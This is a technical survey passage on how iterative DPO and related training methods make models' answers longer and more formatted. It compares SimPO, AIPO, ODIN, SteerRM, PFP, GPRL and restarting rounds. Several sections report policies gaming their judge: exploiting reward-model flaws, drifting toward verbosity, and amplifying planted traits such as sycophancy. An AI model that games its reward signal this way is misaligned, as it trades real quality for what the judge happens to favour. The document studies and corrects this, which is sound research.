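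Dividing by length also doesn't change which answers the judge prefers. If the judge usually picks the longer answer, SimPO still trains the policy to make longer answers more likely. Each round uses new pairs with the same preference, and SimPO has no reference model to limit how far the policy moves within a round.

Self-generated pairs may strengthen the push further. Shen and colleagues measured average log-probabilities per token with Mistral-7B and found −0.268 for chosen and −0.271 for rejected answers that the model wrote itself, compared with −1.140 and −1.927 for UltraFeedback answers. With $\beta = 2$ and $\gamma = 1$, which are among the settings they tried, SimPO's initial gradient weight would be 0.73 for a typical self-generated pair and 0.36 for a typical UltraFeedback pair. DPO would give both pairs 0.5 at the start of a round. SimPO therefore gives more weight to pairs whose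 answers are almost equally likely under the model, and these answers are often so similar that the judge can barely rank them.

Averaging over tokens can itself create a length effect. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) describes a version of this in reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. Averaging penalizes each token in a long wrong answer less than each token in a short one, so a model that is often wrong drifts toward longer answers. Something similar could happen in SimPO when a judge favors length. The rejected answer is then usually the shorter one, so each of its tokens gets more weight than each token in the chosen answer, and the policy may mainly learn to avoid short answers.

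Whether answers get longer or shorter depends on the data. In the SamPO experiments, one pass of SimPO on human dialogue preferences cut answers to an average of 15 tokens, and some were just "Sure!" Dividing by length therefore doesn't hold the policy's length at any particular level.

*Length-Controlled Margin-Based Preference Optimization without Reference Model* (Li, Xia and colleagues, 2025) also avoids a separate reference model but controls length through the margin between the two answers. The paper reports shorter answers than competing methods on Mistral and Llama 3, again with offline training.

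### AIPO and the reference model's opinion

AIPO, the loss that Shen and colleagues developed for iterative training, uses the reference model as a second opinion on each pair. Let $s_\theta$ be the logarithm of how many times more likely the policy is to write the chosen answer than the rejected one, and let $s_{\mathrm{ref}}$ be the same quantity for the reference model. The value inside $\sigma$ in DPO is then $\beta(s_\theta - s_{\mathrm{ref}})$. AIPO gives the reference model slightly more influence and adds a second term:

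$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{AIPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[s_\theta - (1+\alpha)\,s_{\mathrm{ref}}]\big)\Big] - \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{|y_w|}\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)\right]$$

At the start of a round, $s_\theta$ equals $s_{\mathrm{ref}}$, and the first term gives the pair a gradient weight of $\sigma(\alpha\beta\,s_{\mathrm{ref}})$. This weight is above 0.5 when the chosen answer is more likely than the rejected one under the reference model, and below 0.5 when it is less likely. The term therefore gives less weight to doubtful rankings, where the reference model's likelihoods contradict the judge's choice.

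#### Hidden length control

This agreement partly acts as a length control. Longer answers have lower total probabilities, so agreement tends to be higher when the chosen answer is shorter. Shen and colleagues measured a correlation of −0.69 between an answer's length and its log-probability, and −0.47 between the length margin and $s_{\mathrm{ref}}$. In a linear fit, the length margin would therefore account for about 22% of the variation in agreement.

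AIPO's hidden penalty is also much weaker than the explicit one in iLR-DPO. At −0.27 per token, a chosen answer that is 100 tokens longer than the rejected one lowers $s_{\mathrm{ref}}$ by about 27. With $\beta = 0.1$ and $\alpha = 0.05$, its weight is 0.47, compared with 0.53 if it were 100 tokens shorter than the rejected one. The corresponding weights in iLR-DPO are 0.12 and 0.88. AIPO's penalty is about 0.0014 per token, roughly a fifteenth of iLR-DPO's 0.02.

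The effect can still add up over rounds. If training reached its optimum and the second term were absent, each round would give

$$\pi_{t+1}(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_t(y \mid x)^{1+\alpha}\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

This is the usual update with a small extra reward for answers to which the previous policy already assigned high probability. In the example above, the relative probability of the answer that is 100 tokens longer falls by a factor of about four each round. Real training stops well before the optimum, so the actual effect would be smaller.

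#### The likelihood term

With the first term alone, both chosen and rejected answers became less likely during training. The second term counteracts this by directly raising the average log-probability of the chosen answer's tokens. Adding it to plain DPO made little difference, but adding it to the agreement loss improved scores at a given length, perhaps because that loss shifts probabilities more and needs stabilizing more.

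#### Results

Shen and colleagues compare AIPO with the SPPO models of Wu and colleagues, both trained over several rounds with PairRM as the judge:

| Base model | SPPO length (characters) | AIPO length (characters) | SPPO length-controlled win rate (%) | AIPO length-controlled win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 2,163 | 2,423 | 28.5 | 29.6 |
| Llama-3-8B | 2,066 | 1,977 | 38.8 | 46.2 |
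| Gemma-2-9B | 1,803 | 1,986 | 53.3 | 57.1 |

AIPO's win rates are higher on all three models, but its answers are 10% to 12% longer on two of them. The two methods also differ in more than the loss, since AIPO has the model write new training prompts. Shen and colleagues' own comparison on Mistral Nemo is fairer, and there AIPO scored better than DPO and SimPO at the same length. It left out length-regularized DPO, though, so it doesn't show whether using the reference model's probabilities works better than a simple length penalty.

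### Learning how biased the judge is

In length-regularized DPO, someone has to choose $\alpha$. *BA-DPO* (Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi, 2026) instead estimates the correction during training. It labels an answer "long" if it has at least 1.5 times as many words as the other. When one answer is long, the loss adds a number $\theta$ inside $\sigma$ if that answer won and subtracts $\theta$ if it lost. BA-DPO learns $\theta$ together with the policy, and it can learn a separate value for each annotator. The same approach works for other traits that a program can detect, such as markdown.

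This removed about half of the lengthening that DPO caused on preferences from 227 human annotators, with no loss in judged quality. Ferrara and colleagues ran only one round. If the result held over three rounds in which plain DPO lengthened answers by 20% each time, answers would grow by about 33% instead of 73%.

Ferrara and colleagues also prove a limit on what any such method can learn. It can estimate from preferences how much more one annotator favors length than another, but not how much of a shared preference is bias, because annotators would make the same choices whether long answers were truly better or they all overrated them equally. Given this ambiguity, the method by default keeps the trait about as common as in the reference model. In iterative training, the reference is usually the previous round's policy, so any lengthening in one round becomes part of the baseline for the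 next. Using the original model's rate as a fixed target might avoid this, but people would still have to decide how long answers should be.

Most of these losses control only length. Lamparth and colleagues warn that correcting one bias can redirect optimization pressure toward others, so a policy whose responses stay the same length could still drift in formatting or tone.

### Newer methods over several rounds

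Few of the methods from 2025 and 2026 have length measurements over repeated training. S-SPPO does, but its answers ended slightly longer than SPPO's.

*General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (Umer, Mohsin and colleagues, 2026) reports better results from GPRL, which is a form of online reinforcement learning and not a DPO loss. Its preference model compares answers along three learned axes, one of which roughly contrasts helpfulness with verbosity. For each prompt, GPRL puts the scores from all three axes on the same scale before combining them, so no axis can dominate just because its numbers are large. When a controller detects that differences between answers are becoming concentrated on one axis, it lowers that axis's weight and ties the policy more tightly to the reference model.

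GPRL trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct for three passes over the prompts. Its answers then averaged 1,600 characters, about 300 fewer than the starting model's, and its length-controlled win rate was 56.5%. After three rounds with a preference model of the same type and size, answers averaged 2,385 characters for SPPO and 3,249 for GPO, a related iterative method. Both had length-controlled win rates of about 39%.

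The multi-axis scoring may not be the only reason GPRL's answers stayed in check on length. GPRL's training also capped answers at 512 tokens, which itself limits length, and ordinary online reinforcement learning with a single score also kept answers at about 1,900 characters. The choice of judge had a large effect too. GPO's answers averaged 3,249 characters with the preference model but 1,969 with an ordinary reward model.

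## How can a judge or reward model be made indifferent to style?

Developers can correct a judge's style bias by changing how they train it, adjusting its scores afterward, or adding instructions to its prompt. These corrections usually leave some of the bias, and a few reverse it. Most of the evidence comes from fixed pairs of answers or a single round of training. Preference Feature Preservation is an exception and reports length after four rounds of iterative DPO.

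### A separate score for length

*ODIN* (2024) describes a reward model with two outputs, or heads, that share the rest of the network. One gives a quality score $r_Q$ and the other a length score $r_L$. In training, the sum of the two has to predict which answer people preferred, and further terms separate the heads:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(y_w) - r(y_l)\big) + |\rho(r_Q, \ell)| - \rho(r_L, \ell) + |W_Q W_L^{\top}|, \qquad r = r_Q + r_L$$

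Here $\rho$ is a score's correlation with answer length $\ell$ across a training batch. The second term pushes the quality score's correlation with length toward zero, and the third pushes the length score's correlation up. $W_Q$ and $W_L$ are the weights of the two heads, and the last term discourages them from relying on the same internal signals. The length head captures the part of people's choices that length explains. Developers then discard it and use only $r_Q$.

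The researchers trained this model on about 22,000 human comparisons. The rank correlation between score and length fell from 0.42 for an ordinary reward model to 0.01, while accuracy on held-out pairs fell only from 70.1% to 69.2%.

ODIN still had some length bias. Its accuracy was 82.4% on pairs where people preferred the longer answer, down from 86.8% for the ordinary model, and 45.4% on pairs where they preferred the shorter one, up from 39.3% but still below chance. People preferred the longer answer in 66% of the test pairs. Together, these figures imply that the ordinary model picked the longer answer about 78% of the time and ODIN about 73%. The bias probably remained because the training term measures correlation across a batch, which mixes answers to different prompts. Iterative training depends on comparisons between answers to the same prompt.

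ODIN still led to better policies. The team trained Vicuna-7B, an open chat model, with PPO and with a simpler reinforcement-learning method, then compared policies whose answers were equally long. GPT-4 and student raters both preferred the policies trained with ODIN. A plain length penalty also helped, but less, perhaps because it removes only a linear relationship between score and length. The team did not use ODIN to rank answers in rounds of DPO.

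#### Heads for bold and lists

Zhang and colleagues adapted the method to formatting by replacing length with a count of bold words or list items. Bold appears in fewer than 2% of answers in most preference data, so many batches contain none and the correlation becomes unstable. They solved this by grouping the pairs that contain the trait and skipping the extra terms for batches without it. The last column below gives the average accuracy over the four categories of RewardBench, a test of reward models. It excludes pairs in which only one answer has the formatting.

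| Training | Preference for bold (%) | Preference for lists (%) | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 89.0 | 92.5 | 84.5 |
| All pairs with bold or lists deleted | 49.0 | 52.5 | 78.4 |
| Bold head, ordinary batches | 56.0 | – | 76.1 |
| Bold head, grouped batches | 54.5 | – | 85.6 |
| Bold and list correction, grouped batches | 50.5 | 53.0 | 85.7 |

Deleting formatted answers also removed the bias, but it discarded 57% of the training pairs and lowered accuracy by six points. With grouped batches, the correction caused neither loss.

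These are tests on fixed pairs. Zhang and colleagues used the corrected model to rank existing chatbots, which moved Claude 3.5 Sonnet up two places and Llama-3-70B down three. They did not repeat their three-round experiment with the corrected model, so it is unknown how much of the growth in bold text it would have prevented.

*Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) addresses the same problem with an information-theoretic training objective. It reports a better trade-off between removing format bias and learning preferences. This result, too, concerns the reward model's judgments.

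### Training pairs altered only in style

Developers can also train the reward model on pairs in which the worse answer has the style the model favors. For each bias it found in a reward model, *RewardExplainer* (2026) took 500 ordinary preference pairs and had GPT-4o add the favored trait to the rejected answer, changing as little else as possible. A judge then checked that the chosen answer was still better in substance and that only the rewritten answer had the trait. Between 528 and 811 pairs per reward model passed these checks and a length filter. The final training sets are exactly twice as large, so each altered pair was probably matched with an ordinary one.

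The checks matter because a rewrite can accidentally improve an answer. But the trait always appears in the rejected answer, so a reward model could learn to penalize it instead of ignoring it. Fein and colleagues found this kind of overcorrection for length in recent reward models. Adding pairs in which the better answer has the trait should reduce this risk.

### Correcting scores after training

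A developer who can't retrain a reward model can estimate how its scores depend on length and subtract the estimate. *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (2024) does this with locally weighted regression. The method estimates the usual score at each length by fitting a line to the scores of answers of similar length, giving the closest lengths the most weight.

Suppose that answers score 2.0 on average at 1,000 characters, 2.6 at 2,000 and 2.7 at 3,000, and that we rank each answer by how far it scores above the average for its length. A 2,000-character answer that scores 3.0 is 0.4 above average, and a 1,000-character answer that scores 2.5 is 0.5 above, so the shorter answer ranks higher. Going from 2,000 to 3,000 characters raises the average by only 0.1, so the penalty for the added length is small, whereas a fixed penalty per character would subtract the same amount for each extra thousand.

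*Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) also avoids assuming a straight-line relationship between length and reward, by training a small additional model to fit the curve. When the corrected reward model labeled pairs for DPO, the chosen and rejected answers were closer in length than with the other methods tested.

Like a length penalty, both approaches can remove an advantage that longer answers deserve. In iterative training, developers would also need to refit the curve every round, because the policy soon writes answers of lengths that were rare in the original sample.

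#### A test on fixed pairs and in one round

*Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* compares its own method, CIRM, with calibration and with a length penalty of 0.001 per character. CIRM finds neurons whose activity tracks length, paragraph breaks, exclamation marks, bold text or words repeated from the prompt. It then holds those neurons, which make up less than 2% of the network, at their median values while the reward model scores an answer.

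The researchers tested the reward models on RM-Bench, which pairs correct answers with wrong ones. In its Easy set the correct answer has the more elaborate style, and in its Hard set the wrong answer does. A judge that ignored style would be equally accurate on both. They then used each reward model to pick the best and worst of five answers to each of about 60,000 prompts, and trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the pairs for one round. Before this training, Llama's answers averaged 1,968 characters and its length-controlled win rate was 26.1%.

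| Reward model and correction | Easy (%) | Hard (%) | Length after DPO (characters) | Length-controlled win rate (%) | Raw win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **FsfairX**, none | 88.4 | 49.8 | 2,368 | 37.8 | 49.7 |
| Length penalty | 82.4 | 59.6 | 1,881 | 44.0 | 46.9 |
| Calibration | 59.6 | 80.1 | 1,929 | 43.1 | 47.1 |
| CIRM | 89.0 | 49.0 | 2,345 | 39.5 | 51.2 |
| **GRM** (2 billion parameters), none | 86.7 | 45.7 | 2,193 | 37.5 | 47.5 |
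| Length penalty | 84.0 | 51.3 | 1,571 | 44.5 | 40.2 |
| Calibration | 69.5 | 67.0 | 2,119 | 39.8 | 47.6 |
| CIRM | 86.2 | 47.6 | 2,201 | 41.9 | 50.1 |

Calibration made GRM almost indifferent to style on RM-Bench, but it reversed FsfairX's bias, giving plainer answers an unfair advantage. CIRM barely changed the gap for either model. It raised both win rates but left answers about as long as they were without a correction.

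A judge's indifference to style on fixed pairs poorly predicted how the policy's answers changed in training. Calibrated GRM had the smallest gap between Easy and Hard on RM-Bench, yet the policy's answers grew by 8%, compared with 11% without a correction. With the length penalty, GRM still strongly favored elaborate answers on RM-Bench, but the policy's answers became 20% shorter. RM-Bench contains answers from other sources, and a judge may score the policy's own answers differently. A developer should therefore check a correction on answers sampled from the current policy.

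### Switching off formatting features

*SteerRM* corrects formatting bias inside the reward model without retraining it. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that converts a model's internal activity into a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. Many features respond to something recognizable, such as the double asterisks that mark bold text in markdown.

The method has four steps:

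1. GPT-4.1 mini writes answers in markdown and then removes only the markup. After filtering, 500 pairs remain.
2. The reward model processes both versions, and the autoencoder records how active each feature is on average.
3. For each feature, the researchers divide the average difference between the two versions by the variability of that difference, after putting both quantities on a common scale. A high value means that the feature responds to markdown strongly and consistently. They keep the top 10 features.
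4. When the reward model scores a new answer, the tool sets these features to zero and rebuilds the internal activity from the rest.

The researchers used existing autoencoders for Llama-3.1-8B, the base of all six reward models in their main test. The autoencoders reproduced the reward models' activity well only in the first ten layers, so the researchers searched only those layers. Most of the formatting features were in layers 1 to 3.

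Averaged over the six models, accuracy rose by 7.3 points on RM-Bench's Hard set and fell by 5.1 on the Easy set. The fall is expected, because good formatting had been helping the models pick the correct answers there. The gap between the two sets shrank from about 42 points to 30, so most of the style effect remained. RM-Bench's elaborate answers can also be longer, and removing markdown features wouldn't correct for that. Accuracy on the Normal set, where both answers have the same style, fell by about one point.

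A simpler alternative, subtracting the average difference in activity between markdown and plain text, reduced overall accuracy to between 48% and 60%, close to guessing. That difference apparently mixes formatting with information about content, and the autoencoder can partly separate the two.

#### Transfer between models

The researchers also took the ten features they had found in one reward model, Skywork, and switched them off in the other five. The table shows the best and worst outcomes.

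| Reward model | Features switched off | Easy (%) | Normal (%) | Hard (%) | Average (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| URM | None | 83.9 | 73.7 | 53.7 | 70.5 |
| URM | Its own | 78.3 | 73.0 | 61.0 | 70.8 |
| URM | Skywork's | 72.7 | 72.6 | 67.9 | 71.1 |
| Tulu | None | 91.9 | 73.8 | 33.9 | 66.5 |
| Tulu | Its own | 86.4 | 73.6 | 44.2 | 68.1 |
| Tulu | Skywork's | 54.2 | 63.4 | 62.3 | 60.0 |

Skywork's features worked better for URM than URM's own features did, which makes sense because URM's developers built it from the Skywork model. Using Skywork's features in Tulu removed more than formatting bias, since accuracy fell by 10 points on the Normal set, where there is no style difference to correct. Average accuracy over all five models fell by about three points, so selecting features separately for each model is safer.

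Selecting the features takes several hundred pairs. Skywork's accuracy on the Hard set rose by 9.2 points with features selected from 500 pairs and by 6.8 with 1,000, but by only 1.4 with 100 and 0.8 with 50. The approach also worked on a reward model based on Gemma, for which suitable autoencoders exist. A team could apply the tool when ranking answers in each round, but the experiments tested it only on fixed pairs and did not train a policy.

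### Instructions in the judge's prompt

The easiest correction for an LLM judge is to ask it to ignore length and formatting, or to give it criteria that exclude them. The evidence for this is indirect. Zhang and colleagues examined preference datasets including UltraFeedback, where GPT-4 judged answers separately for helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and following instructions, and AlpacaEval, where it gave a single overall preference. The preferred answers were 13% longer than the others in UltraFeedback and 36% longer in AlpacaEval. Exclamation marks were slightly less common in the preferred answers in UltraFeedback and slightly more common in those in AlpacaEval.

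Zhang and colleagues suggest that the specific criteria may explain the weaker bias. But the two datasets also contain different answers, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the prompt.

Results from iterative training are mixed. Yuan and colleagues gave their self-rewarding model a rubric that discouraged extraneous information, but the model's answers still more than doubled in length. In the DICE experiments, an LLM judge that scored answers from 0 to 5 produced pairs that needed no length penalty.

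A more careful prompt could ask the judge two separate questions, as *RewardExplainer* does: which answer is better in substance, and whether the suspect trait is present. A team could test such a prompt on pairs that differ only in formatting, with and without the instruction. The test should also include pairs in which the longer answer contains something necessary, because a judge told to disregard length may start to penalize it.

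### Keeping the mix of preferences constant

Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing Online Preference Learning via Preference Feature Preservation*, try to stop one preference from crowding out the others, whereas the methods above try to make a judge ignore style. People want different things from different answers, and a judge that always favors the most popular trait gradually makes every answer alike.

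The PFP method starts with 10,000 preference pairs from UltraFeedback. For each pair, GPT-4o guesses why the chosen answer won, picking from five options in each of five areas: style, tone, harmlessness, the reader's background knowledge and informativeness. The options for style are clarity, conciseness, format, vividness and consistency. Small classifiers then learn to predict from the prompt alone which options GPT-4o picked.

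In each round, the classifiers assign options to new prompts, and an optimization step adjusts the assignments so that their overall mix matches that of the original data. GPT-4o turns the options for each prompt into two differently worded system prompts, which are general instructions placed before the user's message. The policy writes one answer with each system prompt. The method ranks the two answers by the policy's own DPO log-ratio, and the policy trains on the ranked pair.

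The adjustment is needed because the classifiers overpredict common options. "Format" was the deciding style option in 36.2% of the original pairs. The classifier raised its share to 44.5% on new prompts, and the adjustment lowered it to 34.7%.

Kim and colleagues trained a Mistral-7B model for four rounds of 5,000 prompts each. The starting lengths were measured after an initial round of DPO on the original pairs. PFP builds on SPA, a method in which the policy also ranks its own answers.

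| Method | Starting length (characters) | Length after four rounds | Length-controlled win rate (%) | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative DPO | 1,409 | 1,709 | 13.1 | 6.53 |
| With a length penalty | 1,409 | 1,689 | 12.2 | 6.60 |
| With length-regularized DPO | 1,409 | 1,613 | 13.1 | 6.80 |
| SPA | 1,409 | 2,412 | 14.2 | 6.56 |
| PFP | 1,135 | 1,187 | 15.2 | 6.88 |

PFP's answers grew by 5%, compared with 21% for iterative DPO and 71% for SPA. Its final answers were 522 characters shorter than those from iterative DPO, but about half of that difference existed before the first round because PFP's initial DPO training already used system prompts.

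The system prompts also seem to matter more for length than the preserved mix does. When Kim and colleagues assigned the options at random, answers still averaged only 1,211 characters after four rounds. Preserving the mix mainly improved quality, raising the length-controlled win rate from 11.6% to 15.2%. PFP's advantage over SPA is less certain. Over three runs, PFP averaged 14.6% and SPA averaged 13.2%, and the individual runs overlapped slightly.

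The weak results for the length penalty and length-regularized DPO may be due more to how the team tuned them than to the methods themselves. Kim and colleagues chose both settings in round 1, when they had almost no growth to tune against because plain iterative DPO had lengthened answers by just 9 characters. They then kept those settings for all four rounds.

Kim and colleagues also had GPT-4o identify the most prominent option in each area of the trained models' answers. The mix of options drifted from the initial model's under iterative DPO and SPA but changed little under PFP. This suggests that PFP keeps more than length stable over rounds, although the result relies on GPT-4o's labels and not on counts of headings or bold text.

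### Scoring several dimensions separately

GPRL, the online reinforcement-learning method of Umer and colleagues, uses a preference model that compares answers along three learned dimensions. Its training keeps any one dimension from dominating, without identifying in advance which features are style.

For each prompt, the policy writes eight answers. If $\hat{s}_k$ is an answer's average score against the other seven on dimension $k$, the training signal is

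$$A = \sum_{k=1}^{3} m_k\,\frac{\hat{s}_k - \mathrm{mean}(\hat{s}_k)}{\mathrm{std}(\hat{s}_k)}$$

where the mean and standard deviation are those of the eight answers and the weights $m_k$ start at 1. Suppose that scores on a dimension linked to length have a standard deviation of 0.5 and those on the other two have 0.1. A long answer is one standard deviation above average on the first and 0.6 below average on each of the others. Adding the raw scores gives 0.5 − 0.06 − 0.06 = +0.38, so training would encourage the answer. After separate normalization the sum is 1 − 0.6 − 0.6 = −0.2, so training discourages it.

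The monitor tracks each dimension's share of the total variance in scores. If the three shares start out equal, it reweights the dimensions when one share reaches roughly 64%. At a share of 70%, for example, the first adjustment would reduce that dimension's weight to 0.56 and raise the other two weights to 1.22.

The table compares methods that all start from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, after three rounds or three passes over the data. Umer and colleagues describe these lengths as tokens, but AlpacaEval counts characters.

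| Method | Type of score | Length with a 2B judge (characters) | Length with an 8B judge (characters) | Length-controlled win rate with an 8B judge (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPPO, in rounds | Single | 2,136 | 1,948 | 42.6 |
| SPPO, in rounds | Several dimensions | 2,498 | 2,385 | 39.5 |
| GPO, in rounds | Single | 2,151 | 1,969 | 40.4 |
| GPO, in rounds | Several dimensions | 2,582 | 3,249 | 39.0 |
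| GRPO, online | Single | 1,925 | 1,893 | 41.9 |
| GPRL, online | Several dimensions | 1,699 | 1,600 | 56.5 |

Using several dimensions isn't enough to control length. SPPO and GPO combine the dimensions into one score before training, and in every case their answers were longer with several dimensions than with a single score. In GPRL, normalizing each dimension separately kept answers shorter. They averaged 1,600 characters, compared with 2,104 when Umer and colleagues normalized all three dimensions together and 1,738 when they used only one.

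The monitor had a smaller effect on length. Without it, answers averaged 1,742 characters after three passes. The monitor helped most in longer training. Without it, the length-controlled win rate fell from 55.9% after two passes to 47.8% after five, but with it the rate ended at 56.5%. An overly sensitive monitor hurt performance because it corrected differences that reflected real quality.

It is less clear how the monitor achieved this. Umer and colleagues set it to act when their measure of imbalance exceeds 0.2. In the three-pass run without the monitor, the measure ended at only 0.11, so a monitor would not have intervened at that point, though the imbalance may have peaked earlier in training.

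The evidence for GPRL comes from extended training, but GPRL is an online method that samples new answers at every step. Separate normalization could also be used to choose the best and worst answers in a round of DPO, though the experiments don't test that.

### When one bias replaces another

Correcting a judge's preference for one trait can strengthen its preference for another. In the clearest case, the extra training that turned FsfairX into OffsetBias-RM weakened the model's preference for bold but raised its preference for lists from 68.5% to 84%. Iterative training with OffsetBias-RM as the judge would likely produce growth in lists instead of growth in bold.

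The one-round experiment with CIRM contains a possible example in a trained policy. Gemma-2-9B used 0.42 exclamation marks per answer before DPO and 0.50 after training with uncorrected GRM. It used 0.66 with the length penalty and 0.62 with calibration, even though the answers were shorter. The paper describes this as an amplified bias. However, with the length penalty, the chosen answer was the one with more exclamation marks less often (59%, down from 68%), so the pairs don't explain the increase. The increase also didn't occur with FsfairX, and the counts come from the small set of MT-Bench questions, so it may be due to chance.

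Developers can guard against substitution by measuring every trait they care about before and after a correction, not only the one they corrected. Correcting several traits together, as Zhang and colleagues did for bold and lists, also helps, but only with traits that someone has thought to measure.

### When users want formatting

Complete indifference to style would be a mistake for some requests. A user who asks for a comparison table or numbered steps should get them, and a judge that can't detect formatting can't reward the answer that complies. SteerRM suggests that Skywork's features hurt Tulu partly because Tulu uses the same signals to assess clarity and structure.

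Preferences for formatting may be common even when the prompt doesn't mention formatting. The 36% share for "format" in Kim and colleagues' data probably overstates how common they are, since GPT-4o had to choose one of five style options for every pair. Still, a correction that removes all credit for formatting would discard many of those preferences.

PFP handles this better in principle because it varies the requested style from prompt to prompt. But its style classifier was right only about half the time, so many prompts received the wrong style even when the overall mix was correct. When a prompt explicitly requests a format, a simpler rule is to apply the style correction only to answers that follow it. For other prompts, developers could ask readers which tasks benefit from lists or headings and adjust the judge's preference for formatting to match, instead of removing it.

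## Does it help to restart from an earlier model or stop sooner?

Restarting each round from the original model prevented most growth in the experiment that tested this most directly. But that experiment used planted personality traits, not a judge with a length bias. The evidence for stopping sooner is more direct, because several runs got worse in their third round.

Developers can choose the policy's starting point and the reference model separately in each round:

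| Arrangement | Policy starts from | Reference model |
|---|---|---|
| Continual DPO (the usual form of iterative DPO) | Previous round's policy | Previous round's policy |
| Fixed-reference DPO | Previous round's policy | Original model |
| Merged-reference DPO | Previous round's policy | A merge of all earlier models |
| Restarted DPO | Original model | Original model |

### Planted traits over repeated rounds

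Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, planted a trait in a model, trained the model repeatedly on its own outputs and measured whether the trait grew. (An operation is idempotent if repeating it has no further effect.) They used seven traits, including "lucky" (superstitious optimism), "bliss" (a mystical, effusive tone), sycophancy and misanthropy. After each round, GPT-4o-mini scored the model's answers to 12 prompts for trait strength and coherence, each on a scale of 1 to 100. They counted a trait as having grown in a run if its score in round 4 or later was at least 15 points above its score just after planting.

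The DPO experiments first trained the trait into Qwen3-4B-Instruct with 100 preference pairs. In each later round, the previous round's model wrote every chosen answer and the original model wrote every rejected one. Most runs used 40 to 160 pairs per round.

Under continual DPO, lucky and bliss grew strongly across a wide range of settings, and in some runs they became extreme. Misanthropy grew moderately, and misalignment hardly grew at all. Lucky also grew reliably when the rejected answers came from a model only one round older than the one that wrote the chosen answers.

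When every round restarted from the original model, the lucky and misanthropy scores mostly stayed near that model's level. They rose only when training combined a large dataset in each round with a constant learning rate, instead of one that falls during training, and they stopped rising after the second round. Roe and colleagues count this as growth in their main text, but in the appendix they describe only a slight increase that persists.

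A simple calculation may help explain why restarts work. Suppose the planted trait is 10 points above the original model's level, and one round of DPO moves the policy by half the gap between the chosen and rejected answers.

| Arrangement | After planting | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continual | 10 | 15 | 22.5 | 33.8 |
| Restarted | 10 | 5 | 2.5 | 1.3 |

The restarted policy begins each round with no accumulated growth and moves only halfway toward the examples it learns from. It would grow from round to round only if each round moved it by more than the full gap between its starting point and those examples. More data and a learning rate that stays high both move the policy further in each round, which is consistent with the exception.

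A restart in this experiment also resets the reference model, so the results can't show which of the two changes prevents the growth.

#### Emoji and sentence length

In the continual DPO run that Roe and colleagues examined for style, sentences became much shorter on average by round 4, while the coherence score fell only a little. One answer from a bliss run consists largely of fragments such as "Let it roll in. Let it pass." A coherence score can therefore fail to reflect a clear change in style.

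The emoji result comes from supervised fine-tuning, in which each new model imitates the previous model's answers, with no rejected answers to learn from. In one run, the lucky score reached roughly its maximum while the answers turned into mostly repeated emoji associated with luck. That run restarted from the original model in every round, so the training answers alone can carry a trait forward, and restarting doesn't guarantee protection against it.

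Such cases were rare. One run showed growth, but none of its ten repeats with new random seeds did. Continuing from the previous model was not enough to cause growth. Roe and colleagues found none when they repeatedly trained one model on documents it had written, without preference pairs.

#### How far this applies to length

These results are indirect evidence about length bias. In the experiment, the newer model's answer is always the preferred one, whereas a judge with a slight length bias compares two answers from the same policy and often chooses the shorter one. The planted traits are also easier to notice than a few extra sentences, and the datasets are small. Roe and colleagues measured sentence length rather than answer length, and an answer made of short sentences can still be long.

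The results agree with the earlier derivation, in which a fixed reference keeps the push toward longer answers as strong as it is in a single round. A direct test would use the same length-biased judge, prompts and number of pairs in all four arrangements and measure answer length after every round.

Roe and colleagues recommend limiting how many DPO rounds build on one another. They also advise developers to track undesirable traits that human graders may reward, such as exaggerated positivity and excessive hedging.

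### What restarting costs

A restart discards whatever the policy has learned, including real improvements. *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization* (2024) reports that repeated training on pairs of correct and incorrect solutions raised accuracy on GSM8K's math problems from 55.6% to 81.6%. The researchers conclude that part of the gain came from starting each round from the previous model, not just from having more pairs. A judge's preference for long answers can't explain the improvement, because the winning solutions were chosen for correctness.

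Resetting only the starting model creates another problem. *sDPO* (2024), which divides a preference dataset into parts and trains on them in steps, considers starting every step from the original model while updating the reference. The starting model and the reference then grow further apart with each step, and the loss starts much higher. The final policy has also trained on only the last part of the data. *sDPO* instead starts each step from the previous model because training was more stable.

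In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) found stronger evidence for restarting. They ran four rounds of PPO on a 410-million-parameter model and retrained the reward model each round on preferences about the latest answers. They used a much larger reward model in place of human judgment. Restarting from the supervised fine-tuned model was the most robust approach. Policies that continued from the previous round exploited flaws in the reward model by round 2 and did not recover in rounds 3 and 4.

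Wolf and colleagues also tried starting each round from a point between the previous round's starting model and its final policy. Results improved steadily but did not catch up with restarting within four rounds. The method worked better with a larger reward model. They note that restarting also limits what further optimization can achieve, and gains from most methods shrank after three rounds. They did not measure answer length.

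Restarting probably sacrifices less quality in this setup than it would with a fixed judge. Each new reward model here retains information from previous rounds, so a restarted policy can still be better than the previous policy. With a fixed judge, restarting stops quality from accumulating for the same reason it stops length from accumulating.

### Keeping the reference steady

A less drastic option is to continue from the latest policy but compare it with a steadier reference. TPMM-DPO, the method of Fu and Xue, builds the reference by averaging the parameters of the models from all rounds so far:

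$$\theta_{\mathrm{ref}} = \sum_{t} \alpha_t\,\theta^{(t)}, \qquad \alpha_t \ge 0, \qquad \sum_t \alpha_t = 1$$

Here $\theta^{(t)}$ is the set of parameters after round $t$. The method freezes the old models and learns only the weights $\alpha_t$, choosing them so that the merged model gives chosen answers a higher probability than rejected ones. An extra term discourages putting all the weight on one model.

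The table shows results with 10% of the preference labels deliberately reversed. Win rates are against the supervised fine-tuned model, and length-controlled win rates are against GPT-4.1-nano.

| Reference model | Win rate, round 2 (%) | Win rate, round 3 (%) | Length-controlled win rate, round 3 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous policy | 61.5 | 59.7 | 23.4 |
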